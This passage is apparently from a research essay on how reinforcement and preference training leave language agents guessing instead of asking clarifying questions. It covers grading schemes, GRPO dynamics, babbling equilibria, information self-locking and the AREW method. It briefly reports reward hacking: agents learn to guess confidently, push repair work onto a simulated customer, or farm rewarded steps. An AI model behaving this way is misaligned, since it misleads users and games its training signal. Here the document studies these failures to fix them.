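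Designers can also reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question, as *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) does. When the paper removed the bonus for asking but kept the reward for how informative a question was, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries, and the share of its questions that failed roughly doubled. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then supplied a plausible answer itself instead of waiting for the user.

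### Grading that pays for guesses

A reward that checks only the final answer can discourage questions, even though it seems neutral about them. Many automatic graders score a single reply, giving 1 point if it contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. An agent whose best guess has probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing, while "I don't know" and "Which jacket do you mean?" both score 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

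In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when answers are graded only right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even that guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its instructions might still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer with made-up facts.

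Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points and "I don't know" costs nothing. The average reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A target of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90 per cent gives a penalty of 9. For 75 per cent the formula gives 3, though the paper prints 2.

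Their proof covers a grader that stops after one reply. If the customer can answer and the grader waits for the final size, asking about two equally likely jackets earns 1 and guessing earns 0.5. Silence then wins only if

p > accuracy after asking − question cost

A right-or-wrong scale favours guessing over asking, because a lucky guess earns as much as an informed answer and a wrong guess earns zero instead of a penalty. If an assistant is 92 per cent sure that the customer means the black jacket, and a question that would settle the matter loses 0.1 points, guessing earns 0.92 on average and asking earns 0.9, so the assistant guesses. If a wrong guess loses 1 point, guessing earns only 0.84, and the assistant should ask. A penalty for errors can therefore encourage questions as well as admissions of ignorance.

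Kalai and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous request in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. Whether that answer is an error depends on context outside the prompt, which they leave to future work.

#### What happens in training

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can nearly eliminate abstentions, such as "I don't know". In *TruthRL* (2025), a correct answer earned +1, and both a wrong answer and an abstention earned −1. Training with this reward quickly drove abstentions to nearly zero, while a three-level reward that gave 0 for abstaining kept a meaningful number of them.

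The three-level reward can fail in the opposite direction. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model may start abstaining too much early in training and never recover. Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at a hard question. Three are wrong and earn −1 each, and the fourth abstains and earns 0, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73. It would get the same advantage if it earned −0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each pushes the model towards abstaining. Once every attempt is an abstention, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops.

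*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards caution even more, giving 1 point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model that always abstained would get the maximum reward. The trained model abstained on 55.2 per cent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 per cent of a harder set, and its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. The researchers attribute the better result to the model being able to get high rewards with little change to its behaviour, by keeping the answers it was confident about. That depends on what the model was like before training, so the reward alone doesn't guarantee it.

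All three works concern abstention, which ends the conversation. A question can lead to a correct answer, so an agent that can ask has less reason to abstain. With the +1 and −1 rewards and two equally likely jackets, guessing and saying "I don't know" both earn 0 on average, while asking earns 0.9.

### Training on complete requests

Training tasks usually include all the information needed to solve them. A mathematics problem states all its quantities, and a coding exercise describes what the program should do. A question can't help with such a task, so any penalty for asking makes silence the better policy. The reward function may match the designers' wishes on every training task and still produce a policy that fails on requests from real people, who leave things out.

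Under GRPO, even a tiny penalty for asking is enough to discourage unnecessary questions. Suppose four attempts at a complete task all succeed, but one asks an unnecessary question first. With a penalty of 0.1, the rewards are 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, and the attempt with the question gets an advantage of −1.73. A penalty of 0.001 gives the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without a penalty, all four advantages would be zero, and training would neither encourage nor discourage asking.

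Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a related effect in mathematics. They wrote problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or ambiguous, and counted how often models declined to answer. Standard reinforcement training could cut refusals by more than 80 per cent. Making unanswerable problems 10 per cent of the training mix restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to other kinds of mathematics and to factual questions.

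Ten per cent can be enough because a careful reader can tell from the text that a problem is unanswerable, so the model can learn to refuse only those problems. A dialogue agent also needs to learn to ask for the missing number, but these problems can't teach that because they have no user who could supply it. Teaching an agent to ask requires a training task with a hidden variable and somebody who knows its value.

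Even incomplete requests may not lead an agent to ask questions if the reward covers only the outcome. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* reports that, with both of its rewards for questions removed, the model asked questions on 8.7 per cent of ambiguous queries and 3.5 per cent of clear ones. It could distinguish the two to some extent, but it rarely asked about either.

### Preferences for single replies

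Chat models usually also train on preferences. A person, or a language model in a person's place, reads a conversation with two possible next replies and chooses the better one. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more probable. In effect, each reply gets a score that depends only on the conversation up to that point:

score = r(conversation so far, next reply)

The benefit of a clarifying question comes after the user replies, but raters choose between responses before then. If they prefer complete answers over clarifying questions, training rewards the agent for not asking.

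Raters might favour an immediate answer over a clarifying question even if they judge honestly by their own needs. Suppose 60 per cent of raters would have meant the black jacket and 40 per cent the grey one. Those who meant the black jacket prefer an immediate answer about it, and the rest prefer the question, so a majority vote picks the answer. Asking would have given everyone the right size after one more message, while the immediate answer fails 40 per cent of them.

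Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, provided early evidence that such training matters. They studied "grounding acts", the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements (such as "I see") that speakers use to make sure they understand each other. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 wrote its own reply to the same conversation, and GPT-4 classified the grounding acts in both versions.

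On average, the model's replies were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human replies to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9 per cent of their turns, compared with 10.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. People asked a clarifying question in 3.1 per cent of their turns, and GPT-3.5 asked none.

To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. The first stage, copying example conversations, had no clear effect on how closely the model's grounding acts matched human ones. The second, preference training, steadily worsened the match. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, where 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

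This evidence has two weaknesses as an explanation of silence. First, UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so they don't directly show what people prefer, though Shaikh and colleagues found that training other models on human preferences reduced grounding acts by an average of 7 or 12 per cent, depending on the method. Second, a poorer match with humans doesn't always mean fewer questions. After preference training, Mistral's follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0 per cent of turns, but its clarifying questions rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

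Telling the model to ask more did not solve the problem. With this instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3 per cent of turns, far more than people did, and its clarifying questions matched the human ones slightly worse than chance.

### Scoring a reply by what follows

If the trouble is that raters choose too early, they could wait until the user has answered. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this with factual questions that different people interpret differently, such as questions about "football". Each preference label takes four steps:

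1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For every answer that human annotators had accepted, a simulated user replies to each clarifying question as somebody who wants that answer would.
3. The model gives each simulated user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question, and the direct answer, scores the share of users who got what they wanted. If the two tie, the direct answer wins.

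The tie rule has the same effect as a small penalty for asking a question. In the jacket example, the answer about the black jacket would score 0.6 and the question would score 1, so the agent would ask the question.

Zhang and colleagues measured the results with F1, which combines the share of expected answers that the model found with the share of its answers that were expected.

| Policy | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
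|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The two middle rows compare models that always ask, so they show that looking ahead produces better questions, but not whether it gets a silent model to ask. The models that could choose whether to ask give more direct evidence. The Llama 2 version asked questions about 12 per cent of queries before preference training and 56 per cent after it. But its choices of when to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choices at the same rate.

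Some of the benefit of asking may also come from the simulator, which is given the expected answer when it replies. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at the answer without stating it. Such hints might help explain why asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general.

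Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks. Their reward for a reply is the average result of several simulated continuations of the conversation:

reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + judge's score)

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the user reads and writes, up to 1. A language model judge scores the conversation from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement. To save computation, the simulation runs only a few turns ahead, and Wu and colleagues found that two turns was a good compromise.

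One of the paper's examples shows how the choice of reward affects the score for asking a question. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Checking for a correct solution scored both replies zero, since the first was wrong and the second had no code yet. The look-ahead reward clearly favoured the question, because the simulated conversation that followed it produced a correct program.

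Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the original model, which they tested with and without instructions to ask clarifying questions. A language model simulated the user.

| Model | Similarity to target document | Coding problems passed | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained with look-ahead rewards | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

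The paper's headline figure of 18.5 per cent better task performance is the average relative gain over the second row. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points, and the model still failed most of the coding and mathematics problems.

On a separate test with ambiguous and clear questions about a text, the version trained on coding asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 per cent for the original model. It also did so on 27.7 per cent of the clear ones, up from 9.6 per cent. The judge's score may be part of the reason, because it can reward an engaging question even if the answer changes nothing. With the rewards from the jacket example, where a needed question gains 0.9 and an unnecessary one loses 0.1, the extra questions would raise the average reward if more than about 5 per cent of requests were ambiguous.

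Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Another participant had to repeat information to the trained model too.

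## How an agent can learn silence under a correct reward

In the jacket example, the two jackets are equally likely and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. The reward function favours asking, which gives an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0 for guessing. Training can still produce an assistant that guesses, because each question incurs the penalty from the start but adds no reward until the assistant has learned to use the reply.

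### Paying for answers before they are useful

A little algebra shows how the trap works. Say the assistant asks with probability a. When it gets a reply, it acts on it with probability u, and otherwise guesses as if the customer hadn't spoken. Its average reward is

a × (u − 0.1)

Asking more often raises this figure only if u is above 0.1. Using replies more often raises it in proportion to a. So an assistant that ignores most replies learns to ask less, and then has fewer replies to practise on.

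If training changes each probability at a rate equal to its effect on the average reward, then a changes at rate u − 0.1 and u changes at rate a, so their sum changes at rate a + u − 0.1. If the sum starts above 0.1, it grows and the assistant learns to ask. If it starts below 0.1, it shrinks until the assistant never asks. An assistant that starts at a = 0.11 and u = 0 eventually learns to ask, but its rate of asking first falls below 5 per cent. Real training is noisy, and a few unlucky episodes during that dip could make the assistant stop asking permanently.

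In these terms, Li and colleagues' schedule of training the answering network first raises u while a doesn't yet matter.

*Towards Goal-Oriented Agents for Evolving Problems Observed via Conversation* (Free, Langworthy and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that seem to have gone through such a dip and recovered. The agent has to move a square to a circle on a 6 × 6 grid that it can't see. Some spaces block the square and others trap it for a while. The agent can tell a simulated user to move the square, or it can ask something like "Is the square above the circle?" It loses 1 point every turn, earns 60 for the winning move, and loses another 30 if it hasn't finished after 30 turns.

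With these rewards, a question is worth asking if it saves more than one wasted move. But a question and a move each lose one point, and only a move can win the 60, so an agent that can't yet interpret replies does better by wandering. According to Free and colleagues, their agent wandered at first and switched to questions once it had explored enough. By the end, about 39 per cent of its turns were questions, and it solved 79 per cent of grids it had not seen before. The timing of the switch is partly guesswork. The success rate rose quickly, flattened and then steepened again, and the researchers hypothesise that it steepened when the agent learned to interpret the replies.

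They also added a small reward for asking questions and for moving closer to the circle. Training went slightly faster, but the final success rate was still 79 per cent, so the agent had not needed the extra reward to escape.

The training method may explain why the agent escaped silence. It used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each possible utterance and normally picks the utterance with the highest estimate. The agent chose one utterance in five at random at the start of training, and still chose one in a hundred at random late in training, so it always had some fresh evidence about questions. A policy-gradient method has no minimum rate of random choices unless the designers add one, so questions can disappear from its data.

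Starting with easy cases helped too. Agents that began with grids needing fewer than four turns reached 50 per cent success after 324,000 episodes, compared with 453,000 for agents that saw every grid from the beginning.

One kind of silence remained after training. As the 30-turn limit approached, the agent stopped asking questions and moved the square in a search pattern. With two turns left, a question uses up half the remaining chances to win. Free and colleagues regard this behavior as optimal for their reward, though perhaps not for real customers.

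### Babbling equilibria

Game theorists call a more general version of this trap a babbling equilibrium. The speaker gains nothing by being informative because the listener isn't paying attention, and the listener gains nothing by paying attention because the speaker isn't being informative. It is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing alone.

The standard model is from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A Sender knows a number and sends a signal about it to a Receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the Sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains the number. Babbling is the case with a single interval, where the report tells the Receiver nothing. Under some further assumptions, the paper shows that both sides do best on average in the equilibrium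 with the most intervals, and that the Receiver does better in that equilibrium as their interests become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that these equilibria exist.

The babbling equilibrium exists even when both sides share the same interests, though both would prefer a different equilibrium. A customer and an assistant who both want the right size can still get stuck in a pattern where the customer names a jacket at random and the assistant ignores what the customer says.

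Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a hint of meaning in the customer's words often isn't enough to make the assistant listen. If the listener has a single best action without any message, a weak message should not change it. Suppose 60 per cent of customers want the black jacket, the rest want the grey one, and what the customer says is right with probability r. After hearing "grey", the assistant should switch to grey only if 0.4 × r is greater than 0.6 × (1 − r), which means r above 0.6. Until the customer is at least that reliable, the assistant does best to say "black" every time, and the customer has no incentive to become more reliable. Designers often worsen the problem by rewarding randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards babbling.

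Eccles and colleagues trained pairs of agents that started with no shared language, and added two terms to the training objective:

- *Positive signalling* pushes the speaker to send different messages in different situations. The term rewards variety across all messages and penalises the speaker if its choice in any one situation is much more or less random than a set target.
- *Positive listening* pushes the listener to act differently when it hears different messages. It measures how far the listener's action probabilities move when it receives the messages, compared with an estimate of what it would do without them.

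Neither term rewards a particular meaning for the messages, and most policies that score well on them are useless for the task. The terms only get the channel into use, and the ordinary reward can then shape how it is used. In the jacket calculation, this amounts to raising a or u by hand until their sum is large enough to grow without help.

In the first test, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and must give the sum of the two. Without a useful message, the listener can guess right only one time in ten. In the second test, called Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search for it. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted the runs that scored clearly above what agents could achieve without communicating.

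| Added to the training objective | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, all 50 ordinary pairs stayed at the babbling level of 0.1, even though the reward was correct and messages carried no penalty. When only one agent was changed, most pairs rose above that level. With positive listening, the speaker's potential gain from communicating rose before the listener's, and with positive signalling the listener's rose first.

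A third idea, rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, brought none of the 50 digit-sum pairs out of silence. Eccles and colleagues explain that the most influential message to a given listener doesn't depend on the digit the speaker sees, so the reward doesn't teach the speaker to report that digit. Even the reward terms that worked often led only to a partial language. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the finder reported on one tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

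A user simulator is usually written to answer truthfully whether or not the agent uses the answers, so it can't babble. But a dialogue agent that trains with one still has to learn both to ask questions that bring out useful information and to change what it does based on the answers, and neither habit is useful without the other.

### Information self-locking

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents trained with outcome rewards. They examine how two skills hold each other back: choosing what to ask (*action selection*) and updating the agent's view of the situation (*belief tracking*). In information self-locking, the agent asks questions that reveal little and makes poor use of the answers, and training improves neither skill.

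Zou and colleagues define this exactly by giving the agent a belief, as in a POMDP, and tracking the probability it assigns to the true state.

- The *informativeness* of action selection, I, is how much that probability would rise over an episode, on average, if a perfect Bayesian reasoner chose questions by the agent's rule and interpreted the replies.
- The *belief-tracking capability*, C, is the average total of all the upward steps in the agent's own probability for the truth.

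The agent is in the self-locking regime if I and C are both below chosen thresholds. An assistant might ask which jacket the customer means and then ignore the reply. A perfect reasoner's confidence in the right jacket would have risen from 50 to 100 per cent, so I is 0.5, but the assistant's belief doesn't change, so C is 0. If it instead asks whether the customer needs anything else, I and C are both 0. C adds up only the steps towards the truth, so an agent whose belief swings back and forth can get a high C without learning anything.

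#### What the theorem claims

The main theorem limits how much one training update can improve each ability while the agent is in the self-locking regime. With η for the size of the update, and leaving out terms that become negligible when η is small:

rise in I ≤ η × α × C

rise in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the task. If the agent extracts almost no information from replies, good and bad questions earn nearly the same reward, so training can't improve the questions much. If the questions elicit almost no information, the agent has little evidence from which to learn belief tracking, though it can still improve somewhat by making better use of the same evidence.

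The theorem gives a minimum number of updates before the agent can leave the regime, but doesn't imply that the agent is stuck forever. This minimum grows roughly with the logarithm of how far below the threshold the agent starts, so each halving of the starting level adds about the same number of updates. Similarly, in the jacket calculation, if there is no penalty for asking questions, the sum a + u grows from any positive start, though very slowly from near zero. With a penalty, an agent that starts near zero is stuck permanently.

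The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The hidden fact stays the same throughout the episode, and the same question always gets the same reply.
- The expected reward depends only on how much probability the agent finally gives the truth, and changes smoothly with it.
- On average, misguided changes of belief set the agent back by the same amount whichever question it asks.
- No reply can be expected to raise the agent's belief in the truth by more than a fixed multiple of C.
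- No belief the agent can reach gives it access to much more information than I allows for.
- Small differences in belief stay small later in the episode, and the gradients have a maximum size.

Much of the argument depends on the limit on what one reply can do, and that limit doesn't fit every agent. A language model that hardly ever asks which jacket the customer means will have a low C because it gets so few useful replies, but it may still understand "the black one" perfectly the first time. The theorem can cover such a model only if the multiple is so large that the speed limit barely constrains it. Zou and colleagues also analyse the effect of each ability's own update separately, although in a real agent both abilities share one network. They don't estimate the constants for any trained model, so the evidence that real agents lock has to come from experiments.

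#### Preference Estimation and MediQ

In Preference Estimation, the agent estimates how much a simulated user cares about each of several film attributes. It has a list of films scored on each attribute, and its initial guess is 0.5 for every attribute. In each round, it chooses two films and some attributes, asks whether the user prefers the first film on those attributes alone, and revises its guess. If one film scores higher on every chosen attribute, the agent can already predict the answer and learns nothing from it. A useful question involves a trade-off, such as a funnier film against a more exciting one. Question quality is therefore measured by whether a trade-off exists, and belief tracking by how much closer the guess moves to the user's true preferences.

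MediQ is a medical task in which the agent answers a question about a patient by choosing from four options. The agent reads a short description of the case and can ask up to eight questions of a patient played by another language model. Zou and colleagues count the new clinical facts each question brings out, and measure how far the agent's support for the right answer exceeds its support for the leading wrong answer.

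When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on both tasks with PPO and an outcome reward, its reward went up, but its belief tracking improved only a little, and the quality of its questions stayed flat or got worse.

To find out why, they kept the sequences of questions fixed and changed only what interpreted the replies. Better questions were only weakly associated with higher reward when the agent interpreted the replies, but much more strongly when a hand-written rule or a stronger language model interpreted the same replies. The questions were useful, but the agent used the answers so poorly that the reward used in training barely reflected the questions' value.

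In both tasks, the instructions require the agent to ask a question every other round, with no penalty for asking. A locked agent here asks pointless questions and ignores the replies rather than falling silent. Such an agent would have good reason to stop asking if it could skip questions and lost reward for each one. Self-locking might also explain why the GRPO run in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop test stopped asking second questions, but they did not measure belief tracking in a way that would show whether it did.

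#### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zou and colleagues replaced everything the patient said in MediQ with "Unknown" and changed nothing else.

| | Accuracy with real replies | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

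After training, the patient's answers improved the agent's accuracy by about half as much as before. Its accuracy rose by 25 points without those answers and by less with them. The agent had therefore mostly learned to pick its own answer from the opening description. Its score on a measure of how consistently it kept to its initial judgement also rose, from 78.7 to 92.8.

A smaller difference isn't bad in itself, since a doctor who becomes better at reading case notes will also depend less on the interview. It looks like a failure here because the agent still got 39 per cent of cases wrong with eight questions available, so it had plenty of room to benefit from better ones. The test also can't distinguish asking useless questions from ignoring useful answers, because replacing the replies would make little difference in either case.

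In the paper's main results, the same model reaches only 50.5 per cent on MediQ after ordinary PPO training, not 61 per cent, and Zou and colleagues don't explain the gap.

### AREW

The remedy is called AREW, for advantage reweighting. With an outcome reward, a good question in a failed conversation gets much the same blame as the mistakes around it. AREW gives each step some credit or blame of its own, in four stages:

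1. It labels each question +1 if it brought out useful information and −1 if it didn't. In MediQ, a question gets −1 if the patient can't answer it or the agent has asked it before. A label of 0 means no judgement.
2. After each reply, the agent states its confidence in every candidate answer. AREW labels this update +1 if it went in the right direction and −1 if it went in the wrong one.
3. Within each episode, the steps labelled +1 share a total bonus of λ equally, and the steps labelled −1 share a total penalty of λ. The adjustments add up to zero.
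4. AREW adds each step's adjustment to its advantage, and training continues as usual. The reward itself doesn't change.

Suppose an assistant asks four questions, of which only one is useful, and then gives the wrong size. Each question has an advantage of −0.2. With λ set to 0.3, the useful question's advantage rises by 0.3 to +0.1, and the other three fall by 0.1 each to −0.3. Training now makes the useful question more probable, even though the conversation failed.

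The labels can be crude. Zou and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, AREW improves the choice of questions more than ordinary training does whenever the labels are right more than half the time, with more important steps weighted more heavily.

In MediQ, when the patient gives an informative reply, AREW compares the agent's belief update with the one it would have made after hearing "Unknown". The label for the update is +1 if the real reply moved the agent's beliefs at least as far, in any direction. This is close to positive listening, since it rewards the agent for taking the reply into account and leaves it to learn what the reply means from the outcome reward.

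#### Results

Zou and colleagues tested AREW on nine tasks. Four are versions of Preference Estimation that differ in how many attributes a question covers, and the fifth is MediQ. Two come from FloDial, where the agent asks yes/no questions to find the fault behind a customer's problem, and two come from a benchmark of telephone-company support. The table gives scores on the first seven tasks for two models, with both kinds of label.

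| Task | Qwen untrained | Qwen PPO | Qwen AREW | Llama untrained | Llama PPO | Llama AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes | 15.0 | 24.0 | 49.3 | 18.0 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, 3 attributes | 10.0 | 18.3 | 80.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, all 6 | 4.2 | 32.0 | 44.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, all 8 | 2.7 | 30.5 | 47.9 | 3.1 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| MediQ | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 35.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
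| FloDial, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

Ordinary PPO gave Llama no useful improvement on three of the tasks. In most of the others, it raised the score, which then levelled off below what AREW reached. In these tests, self-locking therefore seems to limit learning more often than it prevents it completely.

Labelling only the questions raised the score in all 14 comparisons, though by just 0.4 points in one. It also improved belief tracking, as expected if weakness in either ability limits the other. Adding labels for belief updates raised the score further in 11 of the 14. The largest gain was for Qwen with three attributes, which scored 32 with question labels alone and 80.3 with both.

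Zou and colleagues also tried GRPO and GSPO, a variant that treats each whole reply as a unit. Self-locking still appeared with both, and AREW still helped. Both methods sample several attempts at each task, which might help them find good questions more often, but these experiments used only three attempts per task, far fewer than the 16 or 64 in the mathematics work.

#### How reliable are the gains?

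To test AREW's tolerance for bad labels, Zou and colleagues flipped a share of them at random.

| Labels flipped | Preferences, 3 attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | 18.3 | 21.3 |

They describe the decline as gradual, but the preference scores don't fall steadily. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels scored 25 points higher than flipping 10 per cent, although more noise shouldn't help. At 50 per cent, the labels are pure noise and should give no benefit, but the score is still 12 points above ordinary PPO. Chance differences between training runs are the most likely explanation. The gains of 60 points on this task are too large to be due to chance, but the gain of about 11 on MediQ may not be.

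Other changes did less damage. AREW still beat ordinary training when it kept only the first or last 40 per cent of each episode's labels, or used a different prompt to ask for the agent's confidence. It did worse when the researchers filled the missing labels with +1 than with −1, so false praise seems more harmful than false blame. If λ is too small, the agent stays locked, and if it is too large, the score rises quickly and then often collapses.

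Since AREW trains on labels similar to those that measure its success, an outside check is useful. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the conversations against written criteria. On the three-attribute preference task, GPT-5's rating of the questions rose from 0.18 with ordinary training to 0.67 with AREW. On MediQ, it rose only from 0.28 to 0.34, while the paper's own measure rose from 0.22 to 0.54. GPT-5's rating of how the MediQ agent used the replies improved more, from 0.36 to 0.67. Much of the benefit on MediQ may therefore have come from better use of the replies, since the questions improved only slightly.

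#### Why not simply pay for good questions?

The same labels could instead be used as extra reward, with a point for every good step. Zou and colleagues compared this approach with AREW on the three-attribute task. With accurate labels, the difference was small, with extra rewards scoring 73.7 and AREW 80.3. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, extra rewards scored 32.3 and AREW 65.0, though the size of that gap is uncertain because the results are noisy.

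They then changed 30 per cent of the negative labels to positive, which created a loophole. The agent that received the labels as extra reward ended up with nearly six positive labels for every negative one, compared with 1.6 for AREW, but its task score was lower, 23.3 against 30.7. It had learned to collect positive labels, since an agent can always increase a sum of step rewards by taking more steps that earn them. AREW's total bonus per episode is fixed, so there is less to gain from collecting more positive labels. Rewards for information gain can also give an agent an incentive to accumulate rewarded steps.

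#### Customer service, and agents that have already gone silent

In the telephone-company tasks, an assistant repairs a fault either with its own tools or by telling the customer what to do. One version has no customer. In the other, GPT-4o plays the customer, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary PPO learned to earn easy reward by getting the customer to carry out the repairs. It used its own tools less and less. This solved some tasks, but those that needed the assistant's own tools remained hard. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.20 with PPO and 0.50 with AREW, which kept the assistant using its tools.

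Zou and colleagues call this a practical form of self-locking, but the assistant talked to its user more and neglected a different way of making progress. The result is good evidence that AREW can correct a lopsided policy, though it has little bearing on silence.

AREW also can't restore useful questions once an agent has stopped asking them, though it can strengthen those the agent still asks occasionally. It compares good steps with bad ones in the same episode, so the adjustment is zero if every step has the same label. An episode without questions also gives it no questions to label. Designers would first have to bring some questions back, for example by training on conversations that contain good ones or by requiring a question in every episode, as the prompts in these experiments did.

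The labels also depend on the information available to the training program. The program generally needs the right answer on file to score whether an agent has moved towards the truth. To score a question, it needs a user who can show that the question missed. A simulated patient with a fixed list of symptoms provides both, but a log of real conversations in which nobody recorded what the customer wanted provides neither.

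## Hidden task variables

AREW's labels depend on a recorded correct answer and a user who knows it. Designers can build both into the training task by choosing a fact that determines which outcome is correct, giving it to the user and the reward function, and hiding it from the agent. The reward can then be a simple check of the final answer, because the agent can't reliably answer correctly without asking.

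Take a shop with 20 jackets, each at a different price, and a customer who asks, "How much is that jacket?" One training episode has five steps:

1. The training program draws one of the 20 jackets at random. This is the hidden task variable.
2. It tells the user simulator and the reward function which jacket it drew.
3. It shows the agent only the customer's message and the catalogue.
4. The agent asks questions, or names a price and ends the episode.
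5. The reward function compares that price with the price of the drawn jacket and gives +1 or −1.

The reward contains nothing for or against questions, though the designers can still subtract a question cost.

### The ceiling on guessing

A silent agent sees the same message and the same catalogue whichever jacket the program drew, so its answer can't depend on the draw. With 20 equally likely jackets, it is right at most 5 per cent of the time. Varying its answers doesn't help. If the agent names jacket i's price with probability gᵢ, and the program draws jacket i with probability pᵢ, then

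success rate = Σ gᵢ × pᵢ

This is a weighted average of the pᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

The probability p of the most likely value matters more than the number of possible values. If 70 per cent of customers mean the same jacket, an agent that always gives that jacket's price is right 70 per cent of the time, even if the shop has 19 other jackets. By the earlier comparison of guessing and asking, a question that reveals the value is worth asking if its penalty is less than 2 × (1 − p).

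| Hidden variable | Best silent success rate | Reward for guessing | Asking pays if a question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equally likely values | 5% | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 equally likely values | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| One value with a 70% share | 70% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One value with a 95% share | 95% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Asking too few questions also limits an agent's success rate. After k yes/no questions, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each sequence can lead the agent to the right price for only one jacket. With 20 equally likely jackets, its success rate is at most 10 per cent after one question and 80 per cent after four, and it needs five to guarantee success. An open question, such as "Which jacket do you mean?", could identify the jacket immediately.

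### Conditions for the ceiling to hold

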